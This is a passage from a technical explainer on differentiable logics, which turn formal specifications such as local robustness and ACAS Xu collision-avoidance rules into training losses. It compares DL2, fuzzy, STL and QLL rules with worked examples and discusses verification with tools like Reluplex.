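# Differentiable Logics: Training Neural Networks to Meet Formal Specifications

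## What it means for a trained network to meet a specification

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a precise statement about a neural network into a number that training can reduce. The statement might be that small changes to a photograph never change the label the network assigns to it, or that a collision-avoidance system recommends a hard right turn whenever another aircraft closes in from the left. Networks learn from examples, and a network that does well on examples often violates such requirements. Differentiable logics are one attempt to train the network on the requirement as well as the examples, so that a separate program can then prove that the network meets it.

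### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses and the outputs are scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score. The network computes its outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

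Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a prediction loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in a set of examples. For classifiers that output probabilities, a common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient on further examples, and repeats.

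Gradient descent improves only what the loss measures, and it needs a slope to follow. A verdict of "true" or "false" has no slope, because a tiny change to a weight nearly always leaves the verdict unchanged. A logical rule must therefore be translated into a graded quantity before gradient descent can work on it.

### The form of a property

Most specifications (or properties) of networks have the same shape:

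for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q defines the outputs the network may produce there. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so testing a finite set of inputs cannot prove that the property holds.

The best-known example is local robustness. For an image x₀ and a small number ε, P(x) is the condition that no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε, so the region is a box. Q(f(x)) is the condition that x gets the same label as x₀. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Each property concerns a single image, so researchers report the share of test images for which it holds.

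Other formulas for the same intuition can give different results from this one, so proving one does not generally prove another. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares a rule about labels with a rule that limits how much the outputs may change. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous handwritten digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A perturbation that lowers this to 49% can flip the label to 9, which violates the rule about labels although the outputs have hardly changed. A perturbation that raises it to 91% keeps the label at 7 but violates the rule about outputs.

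The second standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories, which are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten rules for these networks. One of them requires "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. In the formal version, P(x) puts the intruder 250 to 400 feet away, at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians from the aircraft's own heading, flying in almost exactly the opposite direction,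 with both aircraft at no more than 400 feet per second. Q(f(x)) requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. An engineer can dispute these bounds on physical grounds, whereas the ε of an image property is largely a matter of convention.

### Why accurate networks break such rules

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes ordinary training as purely data-driven. Such training takes no account of the property that someone will later want to verify. The examples fix the network's behaviour at scattered points and constrain it only loosely in between. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that this matters, because a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a highly accurate network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

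*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed these examples to the largely linear way networks compute. A single unit with 784 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.05, shows how this could work. An adversary who moves every input by 0.1 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.14, because a random perturbation almost never points along the harmful direction.

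High accuracy gives little assurance that a network meets a specification. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained five small networks in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks classified 97.6% of test images correctly on average. When each pixel's value could change by up to 0.2, a formal verifier found a violation of robustness near every test image it checked.

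### Proof, counterexample or timeout

A formal verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights and a property, and tries to determine whether the property holds over the whole input region. It searches for a violation, which is an input x that satisfies P while f(x) fails Q. If the verifier shows that no violation exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

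Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes when they ran their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu. It proved the "strong right" rule in a little over five hours. It refuted a rule that the network would either repeat a previous advisory of "weak left" or report no conflict when the vertical separation was large. It timed out on a rule that forbade strong turns at large vertical separation and covered every possible angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds.

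The ReLUs cause the difficulty. Each one either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier has picked one of these cases for every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard and efficient method, can answer the question. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex postpones these choices and meanwhile computes bounds on each ReLU's input, which often show that only one case can occur. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs into cases was often enough to settle the rest.

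No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of famously hard problems. The proof encodes one of them, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three variables (or their negations) be true. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to compute

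1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − q. If the network adds up these results for n clauses, then an input that brings the total to n exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The original argument had gaps, among them its handling of inputs that lie between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

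Although verification is hard in the worst case, verifiers can still do well on particular networks, and they have improved a great deal since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen entrants in the yearly competition for these tools. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, pushes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers on a graphics processor and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

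A proof also guarantees less than it may seem to. Many verifiers assume the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this discrepancy. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that whether they count depends on rounding. The property covers only the network. Flinkow (2026), in *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*, warns that an ACAS Xu network can pass verification in isolation and still be unsafe once it steers an aircraft, because each advisory changes the next input.

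### Train, verify, retrain

Even a fast, perfect verifier can't fix a network that violates the property near most images, because verification doesn't change the weights. When Casadio and colleagues verified networks that had only ordinary training, they obtained proofs for between 0 and 1.5% of images, depending on the data and the definition of robustness. According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), the failure of most networks to learn the property from data is a bigger obstacle to verification than the amount of computation required.

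Property-driven training tackles that obstacle by changing what gradient descent minimises:

prediction loss + λ × (largest logical loss in the input region around the example).

The logical loss is the number that a differentiable logic assigns to the property, and a lower value means the property is closer to being satisfied. The factor λ sets the weight of the property relative to accuracy on the data. The largest logical loss in the region cannot be computed exactly during training, so a gradient-guided search looks for an input with a high loss instead.

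The engineer then gives the trained network and the same property to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample or times out, the engineer trains the network further and runs the verifier again. Researchers call this loop continuous verification. For the refuted ACAS Xu rule about "weak left", Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the fault. Sometimes the property needs changing instead. Under another of their rules, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The rule failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

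Each pass through the loop takes a lot of computation. Flinkow and colleagues deliberately kept their networks small, but verification still took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four. This is a good reason to have faster ways of checking a network between attempts at proof.

### Three ways to measure satisfaction

Casadio and colleagues distinguished three measures that earlier work had tended to conflate. All three use a set of test points, each with its own input region.

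- Constraint accuracy draws random inputs from each region and reports how often the property holds at them.
- Constraint security runs an attack in each region, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient towards a violation while staying inside the region. It reports the share of test points for which the attack finds none.
- Verified satisfaction reports the share of test points for which a formal verifier proves the property over the whole region.

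These measures can give very different results for the same networks. Flinkow and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothes and shoes. Their rule required the true class of a garment to score higher than every kind of footwear, and the true class of a shoe to score higher than every garment, when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Constraint accuracy was 99.9%, but constraint security was 35.8%. On a random subset of the test images, the verifier proved the rule for 19.0%, left 1.8% undecided after 30 seconds each, and refuted it for about 79%, including many on which the attack would have found no violation.

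Constraint security can overstate but never understate how many test points satisfy the property. An attack returns only inputs inside the region, so if the property provably holds throughout the region, the attack cannot find a violation and the test point counts as secure. A test point also counts as secure if the attack misses a violation that exists. On the same test points, constraint security is therefore never lower than verified satisfaction. A weaker attack can only widen the gap, and one that never found a violation would give every network a score of 100%.

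Random sampling overestimates satisfaction for the same reason, and usually by more, since violations tend to occupy a tiny part of a region with hundreds of dimensions. Verified satisfaction underestimates it, because a point on which the verifier timed out may well satisfy the property. In the clothing example, the true share on the images checked is between 19.0% and 20.8%.

### Soundness and later verification

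One question about a differentiable logic is whether it translates a property into a loss faithfully. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, divide the possible values of the loss into a part that means "true" and a part that means "false". A translation is sound if a loss in the "true" part guarantees that the property holds, and complete if a property that holds always yields a loss in that part. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) treats the two together as the test of whether a loss can stand in for satisfaction. Whether a translation is sound and complete can be settled by proof, and checking the proof by computer makes an undetected error much less likely.

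Soundness is a weaker assurance in practice than the word suggests, because it only relates a formula to its value. Checking a property that begins "for every input x" would require the loss at every x, but training evaluates it only at the limited number of inputs that a search reaches. Even with a sound translation, the loss can be perfect at all of those inputs while another input in the region violates the property. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) states that training with a logical loss does not guarantee the property in all cases.

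The other question is whether such training lets a verifier prove more properties, and only experiments can answer it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that end with a formal verifier. Experiments that end with an attack give an upper limit on what a verifier could prove, and random sampling gives a looser one. In practice, success also depends on training and verifying the same property, which tools can help ensure by compiling one written property into both a loss and a verifier's query. Case studies test whether people can write down a property worth proving for a system they want to use, which benchmarks on small images cannot test.

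## How a logical formula becomes a loss

A differentiable logic translates a formula from the inside out. It first turns each comparison, such as "the score for class 1 is at most the score for class 0", into a number. Its rules for "and", "or", "not" and "implies" then take the numbers for the parts and return a number for the whole. If every rule has a slope almost everywhere, backpropagation can compute how the final number changes with the network's outputs and then with its weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights.

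The rules usually cover only the postcondition Q(f(x)), because the search for violations already stays inside the region that P(x) defines.

One small formula will serve to compare the logics. A network gives three scores, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the true label is 0. The property "class 0 has the highest score" becomes

(s₁ ≤ s₀) and (s₂ ≤ s₀).

If the scores are (1, 3, 2), class 1 scores 2 points higher than class 0 and class 2 scores 1 point higher, so both comparisons fail. If the scores are (3, 1, 0), both comparisons hold, by 2 points and 3 points.

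### DL2: add up the violations

DL2 is short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics. It assigns every formula a loss between 0 and infinity, where 0 means true and a larger number means a worse violation. These are the rules as Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, define them, with L(A) for the loss of a formula A and ξ for a positive constant:

| Formula | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
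| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| a = b | the loss of "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which is the distance between a and b |
| a < b | the loss of "a ≤ b and a ≠ b" |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) × L(B) |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if any factor is. So a sum can represent "and" and a product can represent "or".

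DL2 removes each "not" by rewriting the formula before turning it into a loss. It pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then replaces the comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a. DL2 rewrites "if A then B" as "(not A) or B" and then removes the "not" in the same way. It doesn't use a numerical rule for "not" because such a rule would have to map 0 to a positive number and every positive number to 0, which would leave gradient descent no slope to follow.

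With the scores (1, 3, 2), the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. It rises by one for each point either competitor gains and falls by two for each point class 0 gains. With the scores (3, 1, 0), the loss is 0 + 0 = 0, and it stays at 0 if the scores change a little. The gradient is therefore zero, so training on this property stops as soon as it holds at the given input. The zero gradient also makes it harder to search for nearby violations.

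*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) swaps DL2's two rules in its overview of the logics, giving the product for "and" and the sum for "or". The original DL2 paper clearly uses the sum for "and" and the product for "or", so anyone who implements DL2 from that overview will get the wrong loss. For example, suppose the specification is that class 0 has the highest score, and the scores are (2, 3, 1). Class 1 has the highest score, and the losses for comparing class 0 with classes 1 and 2 are 1 and 0. The correct rule adds them to get 1, but the swapped rule multiplies them to get 0, which would mean that the specification is met.

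The product behaves less simply than the sum. One of the constraints in the DL2 paper says that the probability of "people" in an image, summed over classes such as baby, boy and woman, is either very small or very large: p < ε or p > 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, and p between the two thresholds, the loss is

(p − 0.05) × (0.95 − p).

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.20 and its slope is zero, so a network that starts exactly there gets no direction. Anywhere else between the thresholds, gradient descent moves p towards the nearer one, which is sensible for an "or".

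DL2 treats an implication as an "or", so its loss is also a product. Suppose that whenever a network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.5, it should give "dog" at least as much as "frog". The network gives cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and frog 0.3. DL2 rewrites the rule as "cat < 0.5, or frog ≤ dog", and the loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Its slope is 0.2 with respect to the cat probability, but only 0.1 with respect to the frog probability and −0.1 with respect to the dog probability. Training therefore pushes hardest on lowering the cat probability. This could satisfy the rule by making the "if" part false while the "then" part stays as wrong as it was, which is called vacuous satisfaction. The side with the smaller violation always gets the larger slope, so a premise that holds only narrowly is the easiest to make false.

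The cat example follows the rewriting in the original DL2 paper, and its slope reduces confidence in the premise. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) concludes that training cannot use DL2's implication this way, but its derivation gives "not A" the value 1 − L(A), a fuzzy-logic rule that DL2 does not have.

### Fuzzy logics: degrees of truth

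Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the logical loss is 1 minus the degree of truth of the whole formula. An operation counts as a fuzzy "and" if the order and grouping of the parts do not matter, if raising one part never lowers the result, and if "true and B" has the same value as B. Many operations meet these conditions, and each gives a different logic. If A has degree of truth a, "not A" usually has degree 1 − a. "Or" follows from "and" through the classical law that "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)".

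"If A then B" has two common readings. One is "not A or B", as in DL2. The other, called the residual, is the largest degree of truth t for which "A and t" is no truer than B. In the table, a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B, and the user chooses r, which is at least 1.

| Logic | A and B | A or B | "Not A or B" | Residual, when a > b (otherwise 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | b |
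| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 1 − a + b |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | b / a |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)ʳ + (1 − b)ʳ)^(1/r), 0) | min((aʳ + bʳ)^(1/r), 1) | min(((1 − a)ʳ + bʳ)^(1/r), 1) | 1 − ((1 − b)ʳ − (1 − a)ʳ)^(1/r) |

Yager's logic is the same as Łukasiewicz's when r = 1 and approaches Gödel's as r grows. (The QLL paper by Flinkow and colleagues prints Yager's "or" without the outer root. The root belongs there, since it follows from the "and" by the classical law above.)

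These rules say nothing about comparisons, because a fuzzy logic takes degrees of truth as given. A network's scores are not degrees of truth, so researchers have to add a rule of their own. The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues gives "x ≤ y" the degree of truth

1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|).

This measures a violation relative to the size of the numbers, so 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 count as equally false. In DL2, the loss for the second would be a thousand times larger.

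For the scores (1, 3, 2), "s₁ ≤ s₀" gets 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 and "s₂ ≤ s₀" gets 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The logics then combine the two values as follows:

- Gödel takes the smaller, 0.5, for a loss of 0.5.
- Łukasiewicz gives 0.5 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.17, for a loss of 0.83.
- The product is 0.33, for a loss of 0.67.
- Yager with r = 2 gives 1 − √(0.25 + 0.11), or about 0.40, for a loss of 0.60.

For the scores (3, 1, 0), both comparisons have a degree of truth of 1, so all four logics, like DL2, give a loss of 0 and no gradient.

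Because the comparison rule divides by the size of the scores, its value changes more quickly for class 2, whose score is lower, than for class 1. In the Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics, the loss therefore pushes class 2's score down harder, although class 1 has the highest score. The rule also fails when the competitor's score is positive and the true class's score is negative. In that case x − y equals |x| + |y|, so the degree of truth is exactly 0 whatever the size of the scores, and the comparison contributes no gradient. Raw scores often have opposite signs, so the rule is safer on probabilities.

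*Logic of Differentiable Logics* uses another comparison, which applies tanh to the difference to keep it below 1. Gaps of 2 and 1 then give degrees of truth of about 0.04 and 0.24. Łukasiewicz's "and" adds these, subtracts 1 and replaces the negative result with 0. Yager's "and" with r = 2 also gives 0. In both logics the loss is then 1 and flat, so gradient descent has no slope to follow even though the property fails. Fischer and colleagues raised the same objection to Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system that uses the Łukasiewicz expression. If two numbers should both be 1 but both are 0.2, the expression gives max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0 and has no slope there. DL2 gives a loss of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent on it moves both numbers towards 1.

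The product never goes flat in this way, but its slope with respect to one part is the value of the other, so both slopes are nearly zero when both parts are nearly false. Gödel's "and" has a slope of 1 for the less true part and 0 for the other. The 2024 comparison points out that it gives "0.1 and 0.9" and "0.1 and 0.2" the same value.

Residual implications have zero slope whenever B is at least as true as A. When B is less true than A, the product logic's version can be too steep. Its slope with respect to B is 1/a, where a is the degree of truth of A, so the slope is ten times as large for a premise with a degree of truth of 0.1 as for a fully true one. The "not A or B" form in the product logic behaves better because its slope with respect to B is a, which increases as the premise becomes truer.

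Fuzzy rules also don't fully preserve the laws of ordinary logic. "A or not A" should always be true, but if A has a degree of truth of 0.5, Gödel's logic gives it 0.5 and the product logic gives it 0.75. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues averaged the degree of truth of 22 classical laws over all possible values of their parts. The average was 0.93 for Łukasiewicz's logic and 0.60 for Gödel's. Łukasiewicz's logic preserves the laws well, but its "and" is flat over half of its input range, which makes it awkward to train with.

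### The STL score: a signed margin

Signal Temporal Logic, or STL, is a language for describing how a system such as a robot should behave over time. Each formula has a score whose sign indicates whether the formula holds. The score for "s₁ ≤ s₀" is the margin s₀ − s₁, which is positive if s₁ is less than s₀ and negative if the comparison fails. In STL, a higher score means the formula is truer, so the logical loss is minus the score.

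In the traditional version, "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smallest score and "or" takes the largest. With the scores (1, 3, 2), the margins are −2 and −1, the "and" is −2 and the loss is 2. With (3, 1, 0), the margins are 2 and 3 and the loss is −2. Unlike in DL2, the score distinguishes a property that barely holds from one that holds comfortably, and a gradient remains after the property is satisfied. But in both examples the gradient comes only from the class 1 margin, so lowering the score of class 2 doesn't change the loss.

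Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They wanted an "and" with shadow-lifting, meaning that when all the parts are equal, improving any one of them improves the whole. They also wanted to keep the sign meaningful. Their replacement works on the whole list of margins ρ₁, ρ₂, … at once. Let m be the smallest margin, and measure how far each margin lies from it, relative to m:

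gᵢ = (ρᵢ − m) / m.

The score of the "and" is then

- m × Σ e^((1 + ν)gᵢ) / Σ e^(νgᵢ) if m is negative,
- Σ ρᵢ e^(−νgᵢ) / Σ e^(−νgᵢ) if m is positive,
- 0 if m is 0.

Both formulas are weighted averages in which the smallest margin has a weight of 1 and the others have less. As ν grows, the other weights shrink and the score approaches the plain minimum. In the negative case, the rule first replaces each margin ρᵢ with m × e^gᵢ, which is always negative, so that a large positive margin can't outweigh a failure.

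For the earlier scores (1, 3, 2) with ν = 1, the margins are −2 and −1, so m = −2, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = −0.5. The replaced margins are −2 and about −1.21, with weights 1 and about 0.61. Their weighted average is about −1.70, so the loss is about 1.70. Its slope is 0.78 with respect to the score of class 1 and 0.14 with respect to that of class 2, so class 2 now contributes to the gradient too. For the scores (3, 1, 0), the margins are 2 and 3, with weights 1 and about 0.61. Their weighted average is about 2.38, so the loss is about −2.38.

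The rule for "or" flips the signs of the inputs, applies the rule for "and", and flips the sign of the result. The original has no rule for "implies", and later papers define it in different ways. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* uses "not A or B", while the QLL paper subtracts one loss from the other.

With the new "and", the loss can rise even when one part of the formula becomes more true and no part becomes less true. When class 0 scores 1 and class 1 scores 3, the loss is 2.00 if class 2 also scores 3, 1.70 if it scores 2, and 1.66 if it scores about 1.24. As the score of class 2 falls further, the loss climbs again, reaching 1.91 at −3. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew about this and showed that any "and" with all the properties on their list must behave this way somewhere. An "and" of three parts also cannot be built from two "ands" of two parts, because the grouping changes the result.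 This limitation is one side of the trade-off in an impossibility theorem about such operations.

A margin of exactly zero causes a more practical problem. Writing "class 0 has the highest score" as "class 0 scores at least as much as every class" includes a comparison of class 0 with itself, which always has a margin of 0. If the other comparisons hold, the smallest margin is then 0 and so is the formula's score, however large the other margins are. Flinkow and colleagues had to leave this comparison out when they trained with the STL score.

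### QLL: a soft maximum

Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, uses all real numbers from minus infinity to infinity, with lower numbers truer, so that its values are losses without any change of sign. A value of 0 or below counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues chose operations that already occur in machine learning. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, without the cut-off at 0 that DL2 applies. The other rules, with a and b now standing for the values of A and B, are:

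| Formula | QLL value |
|---|---|
| A and B | (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) |
| A or B | −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |
| not A | −a |
| A implies B | b − a |

The "and" is a soft maximum and the "or" is a soft minimum. The number p, called the hardness, sets how closely they approximate the true maximum and minimum.

With p = 1 and the scores (1, 3, 2), the comparisons have values 2 and 1, and the loss is ln(e² + e¹), or about 2.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each comparison is that comparison's share of the sum inside the logarithm. The share is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, for class 1 and about 0.27 for class 2. The shares always add up to 1, the worse violation has the larger share, and no share is exactly zero. With an "or", the part closer to being true has the larger share instead.

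For the scores (3, 1, 0), the values are −2 and −3 and the loss is ln(e⁻² + e⁻³), or about −1.69. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27 again, because they depend only on the difference between the two values. Training can therefore keep widening the margin after the property holds.

A higher p brings the result closer to the plain maximum, but also brings back some of the maximum's drawbacks. With p = 5, the value Flinkow and colleagues used for their main results, the loss for (1, 3, 2) is 2.001. Class 2 still contributes to the gradient, but its share is below 0.7%, so nearly all of the gradient comes from class 1.

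A lower p has a different drawback, which is that the soft "and" and "or" become less accurate. The soft maximum of n values exceeds the true maximum by up to ln(n)/p. If two comparisons both hold by a margin of 0.1, their soft "and" with p = 1 is −0.1 + 0.69 = 0.59, which is positive even though the statement is true. This error is safe, since a soft "and" of 0 or below still guarantees that both parts are 0 or below. The error in the soft "or" is dangerous because it can make a false statement look true. If two comparisons both fail by 0.1, their soft "or" is −0.59. The soundness theorem for QLL covers the limit of infinite p, where both errors disappear.

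For the example property, Flinkow and colleagues also compare the true class with itself, which is harmless in QLL. With p = 1, the soft maximum then makes the loss equal to cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss for classifiers. For the scores (1, 3, 2), both are ln(e⁰ + e² + e¹), or about 2.41, and the two formulas agree for any scores and any number of classes. Training a classifier to be robust with this version of QLL therefore means minimising cross-entropy at the worst input found in the region, which is a standard form of adversarial training. QLL adds something new only for other properties or other values of p.

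Implication in QLL is stricter than ordinary implication, which means "not A or B". Its value, b − a, is at most 0 exactly when B is at least as true as A. In the example of cats and dogs, suppose the network gives cat 0.2, dog 0.1 and frog 0.5. The premise "cat ≥ 0.5" is false, with a value of 0.3, so the ordinary implication holds. But the conclusion has a value of 0.4, so the QLL implication has a value of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which counts as a violation. Someone who wants ordinary implication in QLL should write "not A or B".

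QLL also has a second "and", which adds the values as DL2 does, but without DL2's cut-off at 0. It would be a poor choice for the properties here, because a part that holds by a wide margin could offset one that fails. For example, parts with values of 2 and −3 add up to −1, which counts as true although the first part fails. Flinkow and colleagues used the soft maximum for training.

### The two sets of scores in every logic

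The table lists the losses for the example, leaving out the comparison of class 0 with itself. The slopes show how fast the loss increases with the score of class 1 or class 2.

| Logic | Loss at (1, 3, 2) | Slopes for classes 1 and 2 | Loss at (3, 1, 0) | Slopes for classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gödel | 0.50 | 0.13 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.83 | 0.13 and 0.22 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
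| Product | 0.67 | 0.08 and 0.11 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 and 0.12 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Plain maximum (traditional STL) | 2 | 1 and 0 | −2 | 1 and 0 |
| STL score, ν = 1 | 1.70 | 0.78 and 0.14 | −2.38 | 0.80 and 0.26 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 2.31 | 0.73 and 0.27 | −1.69 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

The losses in different rows are on different scales, so a loss of 0.50 in Gödel's logic cannot be compared directly with a loss of 3 in DL2. The slopes differ in scale too, so an engineer who swaps one logic for another without adjusting the weight λ between the logical loss and the prediction loss also changes the importance of the property.

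### "Always" and "eventually"

Properties of a moving system refer to time. "The robot always keeps at least 1 metre from the wall" is a claim about every moment, and "the robot eventually reaches the door" is a claim about at least one. If the system records its state at a finite number of time steps, "always" is an "and" over the steps and "eventually" is an "or", so the existing rules for "and" and "or" are enough. The same rules handle "for every class", "for every pixel", and any other statement about all or some of the items in a finite list.

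Take a robot whose distance to a wall is 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 2 metres at four successive steps. The margins for "the distance is at least 1 metre" are 2, 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The robot is too close at the third step, so "always" fails and "eventually" holds. The losses are:

| Logic | Always at least 1 metre | Eventually at least 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 × 0 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
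| All four fuzzy logics | 0.33 | 0 |
| Plain minimum and maximum | 0.5 | −2 |
| STL score, ν = 1 | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 1.01 | −2.51 |

The fuzzy logics agree because only one step has a degree of truth below 1, and "true and B" has the value of B in each logic.

The logics differ more on long traces. Suppose a robot records its position every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, giving 500 steps. If it keeps a margin of 1 metre throughout, QLL with p = 1 gives "always" a loss of −1 + ln 500, or about 5.2. This is well above 0 even though the property holds comfortably, so p should be larger for longer traces. DL2 multiplies the losses for "eventually", so if the robot misses its target by 0.5 at every step, the loss is 0.5⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use round this to 0, which in DL2 means that the robot reached the target.

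Temporal operators can also be nested. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave a simulated robot the task of visiting two circular regions repeatedly. At every moment in the first 6 seconds, it had to visit each region within the next 4 seconds. The value of the innermost comparison is a region's radius minus the robot's distance from the region's centre. An "or" over the following 4 seconds gives "eventually", an "and" joins the two regions, and another "and" over the 6 seconds gives "always".

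For the robot by the wall, the rule "at each of the first three steps, the robot is clear of the wall now or one step later" takes the plain maximum of each pair of neighbouring margins, then the plain minimum of the results. The pairs (2, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) have maxima of 2, 0.5 and 1. The smallest of these is 0.5, so the rule holds even though the robot was too close at one step.

STL has one more basic operator, "until". "A until B" means that B happens at some step and that A holds at every step up to and including that one. It is an "or" over the steps at which B might happen, and each option is an "and". Suppose the robot must stay clear of the wall until it reaches a door, and its margins for being at the door are −3, 0.2, −1 and 1. The robot is at the door at the second step with a margin of 0.2, and its wall margins up to then are 2 and 0.5, so this option scores 0.2.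 The other three options score −3, −1 and −0.5. The largest score is 0.2, and the formula holds because the robot reached the door before it came too close to the wall.

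## Training against violations found inside an input region

A differentiable logic gives the loss of a formula at one input, but a property covers every input in a region. In their first comparison of the logics, Flinkow and colleagues applied the loss only at the training examples. This had no major effect on what the networks learned, because a dataset may contain few inputs that violate the property. The DL2 paper had already proposed searching the region for a violating input and training on whatever the search finds.

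### A minimum over weights, a maximum over inputs

Property-driven training adds λ times the largest logical loss in the input region to the prediction loss, and gradient descent minimises the average of this sum over the training examples. This is a min-max problem in which the worst input in a region alone determines the logical penalty, however well the network behaves on the other inputs.

Fischer and colleagues derived this objective from a more natural one, which is to find the weights that make the property hold throughout the region for as many examples as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the number of regions that contain a violation. That count has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a logical loss, both when searching for violations and when adjusting the weights.

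The substitution changes the problem slightly, because the loss also measures how bad each violation is. Suppose one region has a worst violation of size 10 and ten others have worst violations of size 0.5. Reducing the large one to 4 lowers the total loss by 6, while removing all ten small ones lowers it by only 5. But only the second change makes the property true in more regions.

### Turning a precondition into a box

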